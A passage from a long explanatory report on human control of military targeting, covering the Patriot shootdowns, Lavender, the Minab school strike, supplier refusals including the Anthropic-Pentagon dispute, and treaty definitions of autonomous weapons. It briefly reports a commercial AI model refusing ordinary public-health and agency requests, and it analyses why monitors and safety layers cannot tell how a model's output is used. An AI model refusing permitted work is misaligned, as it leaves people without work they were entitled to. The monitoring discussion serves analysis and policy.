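No simulation can establish how often officers approve wrong targets in war. The participants' decisions killed nobody, and no commander was waiting for their answers. They worked for minutes, while officers in war may work night shifts for weeks. The researchers also made the advice wrong far more often than an army would tolerate, which could make real officers look worse or better than they are. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people miss more errors when a machine is nearly always right, because they stop looking for them. Real consequences might make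 officers more careful, but fatigue and fear could make them less careful.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire automatically or wait for its crew to approve. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

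The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had no link to a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

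The person in charge had little time and no independent information. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. It also noted that friendly aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, while the enemy had made nine ballistic missile attacks. If every sortie had passed a battery and the software had misidentified only one in 10,000 as a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms.

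The board called for operators to be more involved. That would have helped this crew only if they had also had a working link and a reason to doubt what the screen showed.

### What is disputed about Lavender

Israel's Lavender system rates people in Gaza for suspected membership of armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew from a sample check that about one in ten of the people marked was wrongly identified.

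The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the army. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they consider the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", and think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. But the two explanations are compatible, because a commander who accepts lower confidence gets a longer list of suspects, which leaves the same number of analysts less time for each.

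The public evidence can't settle the matter. The officers were anonymous, and one officer's account of 20-second reviews may not describe other units or later months. The army's rules don't show whether analysts followed them. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file would help resolve the dispute, but the army has not published them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times reports that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016 and that the school had its own website.

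American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, the same figure as in the three officers' busy shift. We can't tell from that figure how long anyone spent on the school, because many people work on such lists at once and prepare many of the targets long in advance.

Most of what is known about the Pentagon's own investigation comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays. They said the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. They also said some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This would be an error of omission, in which people assume nothing is wrong because the machine has not warned them. The aircraft experiment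 could not measure such errors, because respondents could change an answer only after receiving advice. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder says that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored them to move faster, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If the CNN account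 is right, the software did flag at least the age of the data, and the failure was closer to aversion or haste than to blind trust.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who say the compound probably came from a list that analysts had built up over decades. Reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt the listing unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school.

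By contrast, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. These accounts may be compatible, since analysts may have compiled the list, Maven may have recommended a site from it, and an officer may then have approved the strike. None of the published reporting establishes that AI chose the school by itself.

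The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 23 October, so much of this account relies on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US commander in the region has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack. Even if that was true of the Minab strike, it did not prevent the school from being hit.

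### A reviewer's checklist

Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources, having teams advise on civilians in the area, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. A reviewer needs to know whether such checks still work under pressure. The five measures below can help, but an army could score well on any one of them without exercising much control.

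| Measure | Bad result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Officers approve targets faster than anyone could read the evidence | An open file doesn't prove that anyone is reading it, and some easy cases need little time |
| Rejection rate | Officers reject almost nothing, or reject less as their workload grows | Good software and earlier screening also produce few rejections, while a quota can produce pointless ones |
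| Response to planted errors | Officers approve false proposals, especially late in a shift | Officers may recognise the test, or pass it by rejecting nearly everything |
| Independent sources | All the evidence traces back to one database or one program | Several documents may repeat the same old mistake |
| Power to abort | Stop commands arrive too late, or officers fear using them | A drill with a perfect radio link says little about a jammed one |

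**Time per decision.** The reviewer should ask for the full spread of times, because an average can hide many quick approvals. If three officers approve 950 targets in 30 seconds each and spend 19 minutes on each of the other 50, the average is still about 86 seconds. The reviewer should also compare the times with those from a trial in which experienced officers check similar targets without a deadline.

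**Rejection rate.** Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the proportion that the officers quoted by +972 gave for Lavender. If officers reject 100 proposals at random, they will remove about 10 of the wrong ones and approve the other 90. One approved target in ten will still be wrong, even though the 10 per cent rejection rate equals the software's error rate. The reviewer therefore has to examine which proposals officers rejected and whether their reasons were sound.

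**Response to planted errors.** This is the most informative of the five, because the reviewer knows the right answer in advance. The cadet study is a useful model because it mixed right and wrong advice at random, so a person could not do well by always agreeing or always refusing. It also separated cases people could verify from those they couldn't. Airport security services already test their staff by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. An army would have to run its tests in exercises, or block the false targets after the operator's decision so that they could never reach a weapon.

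The test needs many planted errors. If officers catch 20 out of 20, they might still, at 95 per cent confidence, be missing as many as 14 per cent of such errors. To show that they miss fewer than 1 per cent, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. The errors must also resemble those that occur in war. Officers who notice a tank labelled as a bus may still miss a school that an old database lists as a barracks.

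To check that the evidence comes from independent sources, the reviewer should pick approved targets at random and find out who first recorded each piece of evidence and when. At Minab, a recent target file could have rested on a ten-year-old classification. It would also help to give a second team the coordinates without the proposed label and ask what is there. If that team regularly finds something different, the approving officers have been checking too little or looking at the wrong material.

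An officer can't abort a strike if the missile reaches its target in 90 seconds and getting a superior's permission to abort takes two minutes. Drills can measure both times, and they should include a jammed link and a superior who doesn't answer. It is harder to measure whether officers feel free to refuse. A reviewer could ask them in private when somebody last refused a target and what happened to that person.

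## What makers of robots, software and AI models can refuse

A company that sells an army a navigation program or an AI model, and doesn't want to contribute to autonomous killing, has to decide what to refuse with much less information than a weapons reviewer has. It usually can't time officers' decisions or test the officers with false targets, as the army can, and after delivery it may not know which machines contain its product.

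### Gariepy's autonomous tank

Ryan Gariepy faced this difficulty in Geneva in 2015, on the day he defended Clearpath's pledge not to build killer robots. The reporter for The New Atlantis asked him to imagine a client with an autonomous tank. Clearpath would supply only the navigation, so that the tank didn't run anybody over, and wouldn't work on the fire controls. Gariepy refused at once, because the client had admitted that the tank was a lethal autonomous weapon.

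Clearpath's pledge had ruled out only lethal action without a final human decision, so it did not cover navigation. Gariepy's answer extended the refusal to every part of any machine that could kill without that decision. The same navigation program would be acceptable in a supply truck, or in a tank whose crew aimed and fired by radio, but not in a tank that fired without a human decision. Clearpath would therefore have to know how someone else was building the fire controls, and the client could change them after delivery.

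If Gariepy had refused only to work on the decision to kill, Clearpath could have supplied the tank's navigation, cameras and object recognition while claiming to have no part in killing. But a rule against supplying any part of the system would also apply to the company that makes the tyres. A workable rule probably has to depend on what the supplier knows. A company could refuse to adapt a product for a weapon that chooses its own targets, or to deliver one it knows will go into such a weapon, though a client who didn't mention the weapon would still get the product.

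The reporter then asked about a drone with a taser that patrols a private estate, and about an algorithm that diverts a missile when it detects a human being. Gariepy said he didn't want to think about all that and had a business to run.

Software that steers a missile away from people is a hard case for a supplier that refuses to work on any part of an autonomous weapon, because its only purpose is to save lives. However, an army might fire the missile closer to civilians if it trusted the software to avoid them, and a small change to the software could make it steer towards people instead. A supplier that wanted to allow such work could limit it to parts that do nothing except reduce what the weapon may hit. The diversion software would qualify if nobody altered it, but a tank's navigation software would not, because it brings the gun to its targets.

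Gariepy saw an advantage in being able to decide such cases as they arose, but he also hoped for a law that would settle them. That law still doesn't exist. According to Mother Jones, governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two more years to draft proposals, which might be optional.

### Four ways to refuse

| Means | What the supplier can find out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
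| Refusing a customer | Who the buyer is, and what the buyer says the product is for | The buyer goes through a reseller, changes its plans or finds another supplier |
| Restricting use by contract or licence | Only what the customer admits or somebody else reports | Nobody notices a breach, or the customer insists on removing the restriction |
| Limiting the product technically | What the product itself can sense, such as its location or the wording of a request | The product can't tell whether a person will approve the attack, or the customer removes the limit |
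| Monitoring use | Patterns of use, if the supplier runs the product or receives its records | The customer uses a closed network, or false alarms bury the real cases |

These methods work best when the forbidden use looks different from permitted ones. A drone maker can program its aircraft not to fly near airports because the aircraft can detect its location. Preventing a drone from attacking people would be much harder, because it may receive the same commands when following a soldier as when following a lost hiker, until the last few seconds before an attack.

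Monitoring also has the same base-rate problem as the classifier in the town. In an invented example, a military customer sends an AI model a million requests, and ten are forbidden because they come from a program that fires at whatever the model identifies as a target. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would flag nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 harmless requests. Staff would have to examine more than a hundred flagged requests, on average, to find each forbidden one, and they would need permission to read secret material.

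### The 2022 pledge on armed robots

In 2022 the robotics organisations Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Unitree and Open Robotics published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, Open Robotics says it is committed to not weaponising mobile robots and not supporting others who do.

This commitment differs from Clearpath's earlier pledge because it applies to the weapon, whoever decides to fire it. A signatory that mounted a remotely controlled rifle on a walking robot would break it even if a soldier chose every target. A signatory would also have broken it by arming the robot that carried an explosive charge in Dallas, or by helping the police to arm it. The commitment doesn't cover a fixed gun that picks its own targets, because it applies only to mobile robots. A supplier can check this rule more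 easily than a rule about autonomy, because a rifle is visible in a photograph and the decision to fire isn't.

The photograph wouldn't necessarily show that a signatory had broken its word, because a buyer could have bolted the gun on after an ordinary sale. An investigator would want to know who sold the robot, whether the maker knew of the plan, and whether it kept supplying spare parts and software updates after the photograph appeared. A hardware company can at least stop supplying these.

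Open Robotics has less power to refuse than a hardware company because it gives its software away. Its products include ROS, a widely used set of programs for building robots, and Gazebo, a simulator. It says its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to stop people from using its software in weapons. It can withhold only its own expertise and labour. A stricter licence would give it a legal claim against an army that broke the terms, if it found out, but would make the software less free for everyone else. The volunteers who developed the autopilot in Ukraine's armed drones had the same problem.

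### What Anthropic's contract allowed

The dispute between Anthropic, an American AI company, and the Pentagon has produced an unusually detailed public record of a supplier's refusal. Anthropic's main product, Claude, is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. It can answer questions, write software and use other programs to carry out tasks. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side contests.

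American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It offered Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same maximum value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

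The ban on autonomous warfare still allowed considerable use of Claude in targeting. The Maven platform reportedly used Claude to rank targets for people to approve, and the court's account contains no sign that this broke the policy. An officer who approved Claude's suggestions every few seconds would apparently have complied with the ban.

Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy by technical means or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, which recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the scoring system couldn't block anything. After deployment, the company couldn't alter the model or shut it down. If somebody had connected Claude to an armed drone, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from an official, a contractor or a journalist.

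At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic couldn't build the restriction into Claude itself, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this wasn't currently possible, because the model would have to determine whether a human was involved in the decision.

For example, an analyst writing a report might send Claude pictures of three vehicles and ask which is most likely to be a rocket launcher. A program that fires at whichever vehicle Claude names could send the same pictures and question. The step that makes this an autonomous weapon comes after Claude answers, in software that Claude may never see.

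Technical limits can also block work that nobody meant to forbid. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. The refusals still became evidence against the company a year later, although the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

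### Why the talks failed

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In the same memo he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints", according to Techdirt.

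Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reliability as his main reason for refusing to let the company's models power autonomous weapons. In a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he said such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. This objection could lapse once the models improved, whereas Gariepy wanted states to ban the weapons. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

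The Pentagon objected to a company having any say in lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If he is right, the Pentagon had a practical reason to worry, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to grant one. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

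Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had assured it that the company had no objection to that use. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has few ways to monitor that use except to ask, and the Pentagon treated this question as a reason for distrust.

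All of this may have concerned a hypothetical use, since in April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be running Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon.

### The government's measures

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security, even though using the Act would treat it as essential.

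Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

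Michael's memo supporting the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government retreated from this claim in court after Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly put unwanted limits into a future version of Claude. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and could decline to buy it.

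### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic (2026) explained to the appeals court that Hegseth had used two laws. The company therefore had to challenge him in two courts, and the results conflict.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the measures were illegal. The law before her, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. She held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond before acting. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected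 to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

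According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority was persuaded by evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. These judges found it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting, even if its maker meant no harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

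The fear that Claude would refuse in battle is a fair reason not to buy it, but a weaker reason to exclude it from other companies' work for the Pentagon, especially since the restriction on autonomous warfare existed only on paper. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling and asks whether a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without enough protection would now also be a supply chain risk.

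The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). The California injunction still blocks the other designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't seem to have announced a decision on the request by early December.

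The sides also still describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The California court's record contains only the two narrower restrictions that Anthropic had refused to give up.

### OpenAI's deal and the argument for cloud-only supply

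OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its place there. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which is software that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo to his staff, which the news site The Information says it obtained. He was writing about a competitor, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his company, so his opinion is hardly neutral. But his lawyer's point about Claude would apply to any such software. The request it examines may not show whether a person will decide what happens next.

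A supplier could also offer its model only through the cloud, so that it runs in a data centre and never inside the weapon. The argument for this is that an autonomous weapon has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. A drone that can't reach the data centre can't use the model to choose what to attack. The company running the data centre could also keep records and cut off a customer who broke the rules.

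This would keep a large model out of a drone's last 500 metres under jamming, but not out of autonomous killing altogether. A program in a headquarters could send pictures to the model, receive a list of targets and pass their coordinates to missiles without any person's approval. The missiles wouldn't choose the targets, but the system as a whole would select and attack them autonomously. Waiting a few seconds for the model's output wouldn't matter if the target were a parked vehicle.

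Supplying software through the cloud doesn't guarantee that the supplier can see how it is used. The Pentagon's deployment of Claude involved other companies' cloud services, and Anthropic couldn't read the requests. To monitor use, a supplier has to run the servers itself or receive the records, but armed forces have good reasons to keep secret plans from a contractor.

A model can also help build a weapon that doesn't contain it. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that the section 3252 designation wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Such software might include a small recognition program that runs offline on a drone. To prevent this, a supplier would have to restrict what customers build with its model as well as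 where the model runs.

### Whether suppliers should set the limits

Many people who worry about autonomous weapons would still prefer that companies not decide how armies may use them. Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

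The objection is strongest once an army depends on a product, because soldiers may have trained with it and planned around it. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid something the public wants. A supplier can partly answer the objection by stating its limits before the sale, keeping them fixed during the contract and helping the customer to leave. Anthropic stated its two limits in advance and offered to help with a transfer, but the real-time exceptions that Michael described would have given the company a say during operations.

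A supplier that declines to sell also takes much less power from the government than one that can switch a product off. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from. Those alternatives make a single company's refusal easier to defend, but they also mean the refusal may not prevent any autonomous killing. If every capable supplier refused, they could prevent a good deal of it, but the complaint that private companies were making defence policy would be much stronger.

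Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. People with military experience don't all agree, and the court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former heads of the military departments and retired senior officers.

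Thayer's argument also depends on the law containing the limits that elected officials want. "All lawful uses" allows whatever the law doesn't forbid, and as of April 2026 Congress had not legislated on the reliability of the Pentagon's AI models. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can change itself as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could turn the directive's requirements into law or refuse to fund particular military uses of AI. Either step would let elected representatives set the limits, and suppliers would know what a promise of lawful use excluded.

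## Writing and verifying a rule on autonomous targeting

A supplier that agrees to every lawful use of its product needs to know which weapons the law forbids. Those who draft that law have to define the weapons without also covering delivery robots and self-driving cars. States agree that they should try. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons, one of which holds that measures taken under the convention should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the members recognised the principles again in 2021, although Russia, the United States and others had just prevented an agreement on restrictions. A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution also recognised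 that emerging technologies could do much for human welfare and might in some circumstances help to protect civilians.

Neither document explains how to write a rule with this effect. A drafter could define the forbidden weapons by what they are designed to do, how someone intends to use them, or what they can do. Existing treaties on lasers and chemicals use the first two methods.

### Design, intention and capability

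The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines the weapons it bans by what they are designed to do. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind ordinary glasses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. States may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The protocol does not ban the lasers that soldiers use to measure the distance to a tank or to disable enemy optical equipment, even if one of them accidentally blinds someone, though users must take feasible precautions against this. Nor does it restrict civilian lasers, such as those used in eye surgery and printers.

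A similar rule could ban weapons specifically designed to select and attack people without further human intervention. It would not restrict civilian robots. The rule would probably miss a remotely flown drone whose users later added software to search for targets, because its designers had no such purpose. A manufacturer could also describe the autonomous mode as a backup for lost radio links. The protocol's phrase "one of their combat functions" would help, since it would cover a weapon that could also work under remote control. But a laser's power, wavelength and aiming equipment give an investigator some physical evidence of its purpose, while most of the evidence about a drone is in its software and the manufacturer's files.

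The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its intended use. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful for treating water but not for filling artillery shells. Because the definition doesn't depend on a list of chemicals, it covers new ones as soon as they are made.

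An equivalent rule for robots would cover any sensor, autopilot or recognition program that somebody intended for a forbidden weapon. It would apply to an army that downloaded a hobbyist's autopilot for this purpose, but not to the hobbyist. Intent would be hard to prove, however. The chemical treaty uses quantity as a check on what people say they intend, because a laboratory that orders several tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients can hardly claim to need them for research. Quantity is no check on software, because an army can copy one program onto ten thousand drones. The type of data may sometimes help to show intent, at least where the target is a radar and not a person.

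A rule based on capability would cover any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself, whatever its makers or users intended. Nobody could escape it by lying about a weapon's purpose. But it would also cover weapons that crews operate only by remote control, and it would cover Phalanx, the gun that defends ships against missiles, unless the drafters made an exception.

The word "capable" also needs a careful definition. Suppose two armed drones have the same camera and computer. One carries a target-searching program behind a software lock, and the other could download the program in ten minutes. A narrow definition would cover only the first drone, while a broad one would cover both, along with a large share of the armed drones now in use. The narrow definition is more practical, but it would let a state store the program separately and install it when a war began.

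The table applies a simple version of each rule to five machines. Each answer shows whether the rule would cover the machine.

| Machine | Rule on design | Rule on intended use | Rule on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser weeder | No | No | No, if the rule applies only to weapons |
| Downloaded autopilot that an army wants for a drone that picks its own targets | No | Yes | Only as part of the finished drone |
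| Remotely flown drone to which soldiers later add target-searching software | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes, after the change |
| Munition with a built-in autonomous mode that its crews never intend to use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harpy, which searches for radars | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule based on capability gives the most predictable results for weapons, but it exempts the weeding robot only if the drafters keep the word "weapon" in the definition.

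Drafters could also write rules for the target profile, the stored description a weapon uses to identify what to attack. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) points out that every system that finds and strikes targets by itself must have one. A treaty could forbid profiles that represent people, or require users to understand what else might match a profile. But profiles are only data, so they are easy to change.

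### What the expert group adopted

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) chose capability. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, it adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) said that all 128 parties to the CCW agreed to it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

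The group had a mandate to formulate elements "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument, so the elements could become part of a treaty, a political declaration or neither. In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory committee the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains a transcript. He said the elements describe which weapons they concern, affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to them, and set out related prohibitions. They require human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specify how people exercise that judgement. They also include measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

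The elements changed a good deal in the last nine months. This comparison starts from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in these tasks | The chair stressed capability, and the group added a passage on specific groups of targets |
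| Prohibited uses | Use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | The prohibitions remained in the July draft |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September |
| Where and what to attack | Only military objects, within a defined perimeter | The July draft no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature |
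| Changes during a mission | The weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without a person | A rule on mission parameters was still there on the last day |
| Reliability | Testing, but no separate requirement of predictability | The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| Legal reviews | Before use, and after changes with a significant effect on targeting | A paragraph on reviews was still there on the last day |

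In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer and explained why at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it is treaty language, and the weaker "should" might have suggested that existing legal duties were optional. He said that states might return to the paragraph in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that weapons pass to the wrong buyer.

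The removed paragraph would have placed little burden on honest robotics companies, because it concerned only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Engineers might still welcome its removal, since a rule on manufacture is more likely to affect a civilian workshop than a rule on use. Without the paragraph, the elements are also weaker on transfers than the blinding-laser protocol, which forbids them.

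Switzerland called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis for further work. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. No state got everything it wanted, and the group could not have adopted the text if any state had insisted on getting everything.

### "Identify, select and engage"

The American and Red Cross definitions of an autonomous weapon use two verbs, "select" and "engage". The December draft adds "identify", and each added verb gives a state another way to argue that its weapon falls outside the definition.

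Suppose engineers give a munition a detailed profile of a rocket launcher. Its owner could argue that people identified the target when they wrote the profile, and that the munition only selects and engages. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that in September 2025 delegations spent part of their last day on wording that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had suggested for the critical functions. The December draft kept "identify" but added that a weapon is still covered if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, which defeats the owner's argument. Sari thinks the verbs matter less than which tasks people complete before activation, and would presumably approve of this addition.

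States also had to decide how to treat a weapon that chooses among a group of targets selected by people. The final text's phrase "specific group of targets" closely resembles "specific target group" in the US directive on autonomy in weapons. On 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, in den Bosch read out the understanding it had worked from. According to an unofficial UN transcript produced by speech recognition, the phrase means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. It does not cover a category or class of targets, and a system that decides which members of a class to attack still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

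A commander who orders an attack on the six launchers that a reconnaissance drone has just photographed has chosen a group, while one who orders an attack on any launchers in the valley has chosen a class and left the munition to select the launchers. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle what happens when the six launchers drive into a wood that already holds four others of the same model. The munition then has to identify the original six among the ten. If it can't, it is attacking a class, even though the commander chose a group.

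In den Bosch also said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. A munition that crews always guide by hand therefore counts if it can also find and attack targets by itself. This doesn't make the munition illegal, but it does mean that the elements apply to it, including the requirements on human judgement, testing and review.

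No delegation disputed the chair's explanation when he invited comments, which gives it some weight. But a state that disliked the consequences could later say that it had agreed only to the paragraph. A treaty drafter would do better to write both points into the definition.

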